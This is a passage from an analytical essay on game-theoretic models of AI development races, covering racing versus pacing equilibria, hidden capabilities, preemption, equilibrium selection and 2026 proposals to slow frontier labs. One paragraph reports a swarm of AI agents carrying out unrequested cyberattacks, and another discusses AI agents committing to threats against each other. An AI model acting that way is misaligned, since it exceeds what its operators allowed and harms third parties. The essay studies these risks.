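Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had reached the opposite conclusion about extra competitors a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own version of the same technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Whether anyone crosses that threshold depends only on the least careful player.

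In this model, a single developer is safest and two are most dangerous. Beyond two, extra players make the safest equilibrium safer, provided no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Suppose the chance of winning is proportional to strength, winning is half as good as a catastrophe is bad, and the risk rises in proportion to strength. Polborn's formula then gives a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe with two players, 7 per cent with five and 4 per cent with ten. There is also always a worse equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because a player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk.

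The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins, so adding players hardly reduces the danger of being reckless. It does reduce the benefit, because a small step forward is less likely to beat many rivals than one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a team's own carelessness is less likely to matter as others join and its chance of winning falls. Changing only this assumption in Polborn's example reverses the result, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 14 per cent with two players to 21 per cent with five and 23 per cent with ten.

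Polborn's result also assumes that no newcomer is keener to win than the keenest existing player. This matters because the keenest player alone determines the safest equilibrium. If the number of players grows from two to five and one of the newcomers values the prize as much as it fears catastrophe, the risk in the example rises from 9 to 12 per cent. The more companies and states compete, the more likely it is that one of them values the prize that much.

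In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) suggests another reason to welcome more participants: shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers contribute to it. But Young only sketches the proof of the theorem that cooperation can last, and the theorem's conditions do not include the number of developers, so it does not show that adding developers helps.

Gan's second version of the model makes a third assumption, that each lab's system adds a fixed hazard of its own. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Five labs therefore go no faster than two, but they create two and a half times the total hazard.

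If the first AGI can prevent any later one, only the winner's carelessness matters, as in the race between two states. If it cannot, Polborn's conclusion that a race with more competitors can be safer holds only if all the systems share one hidden threshold, because then a second lab at the same level adds no danger beyond what the first created.

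## Races in which players watch and respond to each other

Real developers can react to their rivals during a race. One can slow down for a month, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it does not. Models in which each team fixes its safety level before the race starts leave this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out the equilibria of a race between two firms that can respond to each other, the fullest account so far of a race with a shared danger.

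### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, disaster can occur at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster occurs if it has not occurred yet, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. The follower's capability does not affect the risk. If a leader above the threshold pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

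A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at a rate of

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

A firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently but does them no other harm, so the worst possible payoff is zero. Development is free. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be higher than α − β because otherwise the discounted profits from a safe race would add up to infinity.

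Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount at 10 per cent a year, an r of 3 makes one unit equal to thirty years. Full-speed development then raises a firm's own profits by about 6.7 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 3.3 per cent.

If both firms start exactly on the threshold and move along with it, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of profit they earn at the start, this is worth

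1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If both race instead, profits grow at α − β, but the firms pull away from safety at speed 1 − g and the danger begins. Hazards can take many shapes, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise each by its *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Calling it *h*, racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + *h*),

which is 1/2.9, or 0.345, when *h* is 0.9. A hazard that jumps to 0.9 at the threshold and stays there has this effective hazard. So does one that starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above safety.

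### The two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh ask when each of two pairs of strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium. In the racing pair, both firms go at full speed in every state. The pacing pair is more complicated because it must also specify what firms do when something has already gone wrong. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, they race. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they pause only if the threshold will reach them within 0.12 units of time, which is just under four years on the scale above. A leader plays its best response to a follower that is racing to catch up, and may keep racing for a while before it pauses.

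| Effective hazard | In the example | Which pairs are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs, or at either | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Racing raises the growth of profits by (1 − g)(α − β) and adds *h* to the risk. If the extra growth exceeds *h*, each firm would abandon joint pacing however its rival responded. A firm that races from the threshold earns at least what it would in a joint race, because its rival cannot go faster than it does and a slower rival leaves it with higher profits.

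The upper cutoff determines whether a leading firm slows down when its rival will race no matter what. If the leader drops to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth but avoids the hazard *h* for as long as it stays ahead. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so the leader keeps racing unless *h* is above (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because only a joint slowdown also reduces the rival's progress.

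At an effective hazard of 0.9, both pairs are equilibria, although each firm gets 0.40 from pacing and only 0.345 from racing. A leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 can advance at the same rate as safety for 0.2 units of time while its rival catches up. If both then pace, this slowdown is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's initial profits. If the rival keeps racing, the leader must resume racing without its lead, and the slowdown is worth 0.340. Racing at once is worth 0.345, so whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

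A pacing equilibrium does not guarantee that the firms will pace. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold races forever if its lead is more than about 0.29, or nearly nine years of full-speed development on the scale above, because it would lose too much by waiting for the follower. The label "pacing only" also needs some care, because joint racing from an exact tie is a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is. A firm that slows down alone from a tie does not reduce the danger, since its rival becomes the leader. Above the upper cutoff, joint racing fails the stricter test because the racing strategies also require a firm with a lead to race, and that firm would do better to slow down. The theorem does not rule out other Markov perfect equilibria in which firms race.

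Stronger rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain, because each firm gains more from a joint slowdown when its rival's progress hurts it more. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.2 is too low for pacing to be an equilibrium when β is 1, but high enough when β is 1.8, because the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so racing remains an equilibrium too.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. The benefit of faster safety progress depends on the shape of the hazard. If the hazard is constant at 0.9, raising g from 0.50 to 0.56 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.88, and the racing equilibrium disappears. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance above safety, faster safety progress makes the hazard facing racing firms rise more slowly. In the example, if this hazard rises by less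 than 4 per unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1.

### What threats can add

Markov strategies exclude the grim trigger, the threat to race forever once anyone has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh show that allowing this threat does not make pacing possible at lower hazards. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat is credible, and it sustains permanent pacing from the threshold exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. With the profits above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. No harsher threat could do better, because a firm can always secure the value of a joint race by racing. Strategies don't need to depend on past cheating here, because a firm that cheats gains a lead, and the pacing strategies already respond to leads.

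The result about threats covers a wider range of profit functions, including ones that differ between the firms. When they differ, pacing can last only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point along the path, so the outcome depends on the firm with the most to gain from a race.

Threats can help firms cooperate in a more dangerous way. Suppose the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and α is larger than r plus the hazard. Then there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Profits rise so steeply with a lead that each firm prefers being far ahead some of the time to being level all of the time. But the first turn takes the leader above the safety threshold, so the extra profit comes with a risk that joint pacing would have avoided. The example does not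 meet the condition on α, because its α is 2 and r plus the hazard is 3.9.

Could some such arrangement prevent a race when the hazard is low? Fudenberg and Koh prove that none can if *h* is below the lower cutoff and

r + *h* > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is then a permanent joint race. Each firm can on its own secure the value of racing, so an equilibrium must give the two firms together at least twice that value. Only a permanent joint race does so when the future counts for little enough. In the example, the right-hand side is 5, while *r* + *h* is at most 3.5 when the hazard is low. Permanent pacing is impossible there, but the theorem does not settle whether the firms could take turns.

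They also prove an upper bound on the probability of disaster across all subgame-perfect equilibria, provided that r is above α and g is above one half. The proof repeatedly raises the payoff that each firm is known to be able to guarantee itself, starting from the value of racing. If a firm pauses for a while, its rival can wait for safety, follow the threshold and earn safe profits, so the rival will not accept an equilibrium that gives it less. Since disaster would ruin both firms, a rival that protects its own profits partly protects the paused firm's as well. This raises the paused firm's guarantee, and repeating the argument with the higher guarantee raises it again. An equilibrium with too much risk would give at least one firm less than it can guarantee itself.

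The ceiling is often of little use in practice. When permanent racing is an equilibrium, the ceiling cannot be lower than the risk from racing. Even above the upper cutoff, the hazard may have to be very high before the ceiling falls below that risk. For example, with g at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the ceiling still equals the risk from racing when the constant hazard is 10, which is fifty times the upper cutoff.

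### Concealed capabilities

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at all times. AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a system and deploying it. Rivals see the system only when it is deployed, and it creates no profit or danger before then.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of 1 − g for each unit of time the lag lasts. Once its first faster system comes out, the rival races too, but the lead is permanent. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. If *h* is below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the lag. If *h* is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would not want to race ahead even if its rival never noticed. If *h* is between the cutoffs and the hazard also stays below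 (1 − g)α at every distance, there is a longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

In the worked example, with a constant hazard and one unit of time equal to thirty years, the longest lag is 2.6 years at a hazard of 2 per cent a year and 18 years at 3 per cent. A company that holds systems back for a few months is well within both limits. But the limits depend on how strongly profits respond to a lead. If a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits at 100 per cent a year and its rival's lowers them at 95 per cent, with the discount rate and g unchanged, the longest lag at a hazard of 3 per cent a year is about seven weeks.

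Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal the systems they have in-house. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They assume that an undeployed system is harmless, but this is doubtful, since METR has studied the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden systems were dangerous from the day they were built, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger sooner, and would probably be less tempted to do so. Its rival, though, would share that danger without knowing about it.

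### When strategies do not settle what happens

In a game with separate turns, the players' strategies determine the outcome, apart from chance. When players can change their speed at any instant, the strategies may not be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm races except when its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, where it moves at the speed of safety. Both firms start below the threshold, race, and reach it at the same moment. Two paths are then consistent with their strategies. The firms might follow the threshold forever, which is perfectly safe and is what the strategies seem to prescribe. They might also race straight through it, because they would be on the threshold for only an instant, and their speed at one instant has no effect on their capability.

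Dividing time into short periods does not really solve this, because the outcome can depend on how long each period is. Suppose the firms start at 0, the threshold starts at 1 and g is 0.5, so the firms would meet the threshold at 2. If each period lasts 1 unit, the firms land exactly on the threshold and stay there. If each lasts 0.75, they jump over it and race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh's remedy is to first allow a firm any speed that is an average of the speeds its strategy prescribes at the current state and at states arbitrarily close to it. This guarantees that at least one path exists. At the threshold in the example, a firm may move at any speed from 0.5 to 1, so both the safe path and the race remain possible. Fudenberg and Koh then value each pair of strategies, for each firm, by the allowed path that is best for that firm. In an equilibrium, a single path must give both firms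 their best values, and neither firm can gain a better path by deviating. The definitions are consistent but somewhat optimistic, because both firms in a pacing equilibrium must expect the good path even though their strategies also allow a worse one.

Games in which each player chooses when to make a single move have a related difficulty. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) study two firms deciding when to adopt an invention. They had to devise a richer description of strategies so that play in continuous time would match the limit of play in shorter and shorter periods.

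### Stopping for good

A firm that pauses may find it hard to start again if its researchers leave and it sells its computers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the extreme case in which stopping is permanent. Each of the two firms develops at full speed until it stops. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the level of technology at which a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the same level. A firm can stop there without fear of falling behind, because it knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. The leading firm also never stops before the level that a firm would choose if its rival had never started.

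These limits can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of their examples, the prize grows by 0.3 per unit of technology, each firm's share depends on its lead, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 0.4 per unit. A firm without an active rival stops at a technology level of about 1.9, after running a 44 per cent risk of disaster. Two competing firms have an equilibrium in which both stop at the upper limit of 3.5, after running a 78 per cent risk. Most of this danger exists even without competition, because the firm values disaster only as lost profit.

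Delay in noticing that a rival has stopped prolongs the race. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they go past the old limit by an amount that shrinks with the average delay.

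Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. When each firm would prefer to stop at once if its rival did, Fudenberg and Koh find that low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate trust. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because the rival of a firm that stops first then responds quickly.

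### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* arrives at a bleaker result. Two states each decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Safety research takes time, so the probability *q* that AGI is safe rises as they wait. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins *V* if its AGI is safe. If it is not, both states lose D. In the winner-takes-all version, the payoffs are

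first: *q*V − (1 − *q*)D − *I*

second: −(1 − *q*)D.

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels, as it did against a racing rival in the stag hunt. Going first is better when *V* exceeds *I*/*q*, but the first state expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*. The suicide region lies between these two values.

If *I* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and D is 20, this region runs from 1.25 to 6.25. At a *V* of 3, the first state expects to lose 2.6 and the second 4, so each would rather be first. Doubling D raises the top of the region to 11.25 but does not change the bottom. A worse disaster therefore does not deter either state in this model. It can even encourage deployment if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a state puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent, going first seems to reduce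 its expected loss from disaster by 5 per cent of D, or 1. That equals the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy an AGI of any value.

The second state's payoff assumes that somebody deploys. If *V* is 3, joint waiting is also an equilibrium of the one-shot game, like the joint pause in the stag hunt. Whether it can last depends on what the states expect later. Suppose they know that *V* will one day pass 6.25. Deployment will then be worth it even without a rival, so each state will want to deploy just before the other does. Knowing this, each will want to move a little earlier, and this reasoning repeats back to the point where *V* is 1.25, where going first is no better than going second and both expect to lose 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does not derive this, because it compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best timing to later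 work. Fudenberg and Tirole found the same pattern for two firms adopting a technology, where the threat of preemption makes the payoffs from going first and second equal. They also found that waiting and adopting together late is an equilibrium if the gain from going first is small enough.

The suicide region differs from the race with a safety threshold because no one can respond after a rival has moved. In the race with a threshold, a firm that speeds up gains its lead gradually, so its rival sees this and speeds up too, and both have future profits to protect. In the suicide region, the first deployment ends the game, so nobody can punish it and the loser has no second chance. The danger is shared in both models, so shared danger alone cannot explain why only one allows restraint. A real race to AGI would be closer to the suicide region if the final step took less time than a rival needs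 to notice and react, and if coming second were worth almost nothing.

This also explains the proposed remedies. In the numerical example, a treaty that gave the second state four-ninths of the prize would close the region. So would a deposit that the first state could forfeit, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster and admits that no one could post that much. That figure assumes that the state loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. However, the paper proposes confiscating the deposit whenever a state deploys without a safety certificate, and on those terms a deposit of 8 would be enough in the example, instead of 40. Inspections would calm the race early on but might set off a sprint near the end, when a state learns that its rival is about to finish.

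Going second can be an advantage if disasters are survivable. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make firms deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar, but can also make them wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. A state in the suicide region has no such reason to wait, because a rival's failure would ruin it too.

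### Two firms and a safety speed that nobody controls

Fudenberg and Koh's race with a safety threshold has two firms and no newcomers. If the frontier moves at half speed, an outsider one unit behind and racing at full speed catches up after two units of time, but it would never catch firms that were also racing. Pacing therefore has to suit everyone who could reach the frontier, not only those already there.

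Both firms also agree on the hazard. If they disagreed, pacing would be possible only if the less worried firm's estimate reached the lower cutoff, just as a joint pause depended on the less worried state's estimate.

The requirement that r exceed α − β keeps the lower cutoff below (1 − g)r. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a g of 0.5, pacing is therefore an equilibrium at any effective hazard of 5 per cent a year or more, however profitable AI is. This reassuring result depends on the requirement, which is there to keep payoffs finite. A boom in which both firms' profits grew faster than the discount rate for some years, and then slowed, would need a different model, and racing might well be harder to resist during the boom. Two other simplifications make pacing look harder to sustain. Firms that cared about harm to people outside the industry would be readier to pace, as Fudenberg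 and Koh point out, and so, probably, would firms that had to pay more for faster development.

Finally, nobody in the model can speed up safety progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) makes that progress depend on how much computing power a lab gives it, and compares taking the power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the main scenario, and from 25 to 14 per cent in a milder one. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. In Gan's model, a regulator sets the limits and there is no rival to respond. In a race between two firms, safety work by either would raise the threshold for both, so each would be tempted to leave it to the other. But a firm that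 expected faster safety progress to remove the racing equilibrium would have a reason to fund the work alone.

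## Which equilibrium would be played

In Fudenberg and Koh's race, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a middle range of hazards, and the model does not determine which one the firms will play. This problem is usually worse in games that go on for years, because players can respond to anything that has happened so far.

### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* shows how bad the problem is. It got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published a proof. Suppose the same players play the same game every year, with no known last year. If they are patient enough, every set of average payoffs that they could produce by following some schedule of actions is the outcome of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the least its rivals could hold it to. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria, which needs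 a mild extra condition when there are three or more players.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for joint pacing, 2 for joint racing, and 4 and 0 when only one developer races, each developer can guarantee itself at least 2 by always racing. Besides permanent pacing and permanent racing, the equilibria include a lopsided deal in which A races alone every fourth year and both pace in the other three, which gives A an average of 3.25 and B an average of 2.25. B accepts this because refusing would start a permanent race, worth 2 a year. The deal holds if each year counts nine tenths as much as the one before. With very patient players, A could race alone in almost one year out of three before B preferred the permanent race.

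The theory loses most of its predictive power because it allows so many equilibria. Two patient developers could race together in every year, in no year or in any fraction of years, and an analyst could call each record an equilibrium. A subsidy for pacing would change the set of possible payoffs, but the theorem does not determine which of them the developers received before the subsidy or would receive after it.

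A race to AGI changes from year to year. Prajit Dutta extended the folk theorem in 1995 to games with changing states, roughly on condition that the starting state makes no difference to what players can achieve in the long run. A race in which an early lead can become permanent breaks that condition, so it may have fewer equilibria than the theorem would suggest, though it can still easily have two.

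### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. In a game with two players and two actions, one equilibrium *risk-dominates* the other if the product of what each player would lose by being the only one to leave it is larger. If the game is symmetric, this picks the action that does better against a rival equally likely to take either.

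Payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria in the stag hunt where joint pacing gives each developer 4, racing gives 3 whatever the rival does, and pacing alone gives 0. Joint pacing payoff-dominates. A developer loses 1 by leaving joint pacing and 3 by leaving joint racing, so the products of the two developers' losses are 1 and 9, and joint racing risk-dominates. In the stag hunt in Clifton's research agenda, joint pacing gives 3, racing alone gives 2, joint racing gives 1 and pacing alone gives 0. Both losses are 1, so the products tie. For pacing to do at least as well as racing, a developer needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will pace, compared with 75 per cent in the first game.

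Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players would see which equilibrium was better for all of them. Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance instead. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that an agreement between the players to pace may carry no information. With Clifton's payoffs, a developer that secretly intends to race gets 2 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, so it would promise to pace whether it meant to pace or race.

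A little private uncertainty can also lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993. In the earlier example with two states, catastrophe was nine times as bad as victory was good, and defeat was as bad as victory was good. A joint pause was an equilibrium whenever the chance of losing control of superintelligence exceeded 10 per cent. Now suppose each state has a private estimate of that chance, with a small error. A state whose estimate is below 10 per cent races. A state just above 10 per cent knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it expects the rival to race at least half the time, and it races too. The same reasoning then applies to states with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to about 18 per cent. Above that, pausing is the better reply even to a rival equally likely to race or pause.

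When the risk is between 10 and 18 per cent, therefore, a joint pause that looked like an equilibrium is not one. Above 18 per cent, the joint pause and the joint race are both equilibria. If defeat is five times as bad, this threshold rises from 18 to 31 per cent, so fear of losing can rule out a joint pause over a wide range of risks even when both states would prefer it.

### Good strategies from different equilibria

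Playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees a developer very little, because its rival may be playing its part in a different equilibrium. In Clifton's example of chicken, a player that races alone gains 1 and its rival loses 1, but if both race, each loses 10. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which its rival yields. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both race and lose 10.

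Clifton calls this the *equilibrium selection problem* and thinks it could arise between AI agents that companies have trained with good intentions. Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, must repeatedly decide who releases a product first. Going first is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, going second is worth nothing, and a clash is disastrous for both. A's company trains its agent to take turns, which gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 0.5. B's company thinks fairness means equal gains, so its agent expects to go first four times out of five, which gives each an average of 0.8. Both rules are defensible, and two agents with the same rule would cooperate. But each agent has also learned to punish cheating, so when A and B meet, each punishes the other for following a different rule.

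A player in a game of chicken can try to make the other yield by committing first, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Clifton warns that AI systems or their overseers might race to make such commitments. Transparency could help, because a state watching its rival can spot a doomsday device under construction. It could also hurt by giving players more reason to commit, since a commitment does little unless the rival can see it.

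### A threat that a shared prior would prevent

Clifton's second problem concerns *priors*, the probabilities players start from before they see any evidence. Suppose one state threatens to sabotage another's data centres unless the second state hands over some chips. The target cannot tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 from sabotage, so it gives in only if it thinks the chance that the threat is binding is above 20 per cent.

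A threatener that can commit itself does so only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it believes that the target puts the chance at 30 per cent, but the target puts it at 10. The threatener commits itself, the target refuses, and the sabotage goes ahead, which neither wanted. If both had started from 10 per cent and known it, the threatener would not have made the threat. If both had started from 30, the target would have given in. A shared prior prevents the sabotage in both cases, but at 30 per cent the extortion succeeds.

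In all of Clifton's remedies, developers coordinate before deployment. They could build a single agent together, or they could agree on a measure of everyone's welfare and build agents that jointly maximise it and punish departures from it. If that is too difficult, they could agree on a bargaining procedure and a way to set priors only for the most dangerous encounters. Averaging the beliefs that agents report would not work, because the target of a threat would understate how seriously it took the threat. Clifton suggests agreeing in advance on how to score beliefs against evidence that both sides can see, and using the beliefs that score best. How an agent should decide whether an encounter is dangerous enough to call for this procedure is an open question.

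One reader replied that developers able to coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent instead of two. The reader thought the real difficulty was that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, and that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for perfectly rational agents. The reader also doubted that every welfare measure is maximised by some equilibrium, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma no equilibrium maximises the sum of the payoffs. Another reader, Michael Dennis, answered that developers may be able to agree on some things without having time to settle every possible encounter, so agents could know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate. Dennis also saw reasons to want many agents, since they avoid a single point of failure and keep power from concentrating in one place. Dennis's answer seems right to me for rival companies, which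 might share a bargaining protocol long before they would share a model.

### What players would have to know

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave the standard explanation in 1995 for why players' beliefs about each other should form an equilibrium. If two players, A and B, each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes they will do, then A's belief about B and B's belief about A, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium.

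In the stag hunt with a 75 per cent threshold, for example, suppose A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to pace, but knows that B thinks A is only 50 per cent likely to pace. If B is rational, it will race, because 50 per cent is below the threshold. A can work this out, so A cannot go on believing that B will probably pace. The players' beliefs are consistent only if each expects the other to play only best replies to the other's own beliefs.

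With three players, A and B can disagree about what C will do. Suppose A will pace if it thinks C is at least 60 per cent likely to pace, B will pace if it thinks C is at least 40 per cent likely to pace, and C does equally well either way. If A puts the chance at 90 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent, A paces and B races. Both are rational and each knows what the other thinks, but no single strategy for C would make both choices best replies.

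Aumann and Brandenburger therefore need two stronger conditions for three or more players. The players must share a common prior, and their beliefs must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree, so under these conditions A and B must hold the same beliefs about C. The conditions also prevent a player from treating its rivals' independent choices as linked.

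The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they do not determine which equilibrium the players will expect. Still, they match the race poorly. Several companies and at least two states take part, and their leaders openly disagree about the danger, which is hard to reconcile with a common prior. An analyst who assumes the developers are in equilibrium is assuming a good deal about what they know of each other.

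### The call to pace the frontier

The proposals of autumn 2026 can be read as attempts to change what developers expect of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The plan has three steps: each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only.

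Admitting evaluators could let each company check whether the others have slowed down, though it would not itself slow anyone. The plan therefore assumes that rivals would match a slowdown they could verify. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as seeing "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each company would race even if it knew the others would slow down.

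The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. By Aumann's argument, their agreement is weak evidence that they would slow down, since a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company that saw no danger might still welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead.

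*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different account of how rivals respond, in which recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This "Race to the Top" changes rivals' payoffs, because a company that doesn't match the practice loses staff. The mechanism is plausible for practices that put a company at little disadvantage. A slowdown is harder to spread this way, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains ground as well as losing recruits. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

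The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

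A delay signals concern about safety only if a company without that concern would have been unwilling to delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replies that a whistleblower could easily expose such a public statement if it were false, and a third points out that Anthropic has also moved researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to dismiss. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question. But Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what rivals did, so even a rival that believed the statement would learn little about how Anthropic would respond if it slowed down too.

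### Stopping alone

A public dispute began at the end of October over whether a company should go further and stop by itself. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that safety-minded companies must stop and their employees must quit even if the race goes on without them. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. If that fails, under Plan C the safety-minded companies at the front would pause together while their joint lead lasts. They would "burn the lead" on safety research with the strongest AI available and release a superintelligence just before a less careful rival could.

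Alexander argues against SURA on the assumption that some rivals will race whatever the careful companies do. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the same assumption explicit, arguing that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. Given such rivals, stopping just lets them win the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that an extreme version of SURA could ruin Plan C but expects moderate versions to help both plans, and thinks that employees who resign and raise the alarm do change minds. A resignation is at least a costly signal, since someone who saw no danger would rarely give up the job.

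Plan C also has selection problems. The careful companies must trust each other to stop at the same moment, near the end, when a company would gain most by secretly continuing. They also need a lead they can give up, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is effectively the same as openly racing to win. This is nearly true from a rival's perspective. A company that intends to pause at the last moment behaves until then just like one that never intends to pause, so a rival that sees only the racing has no reason to expect a pause.

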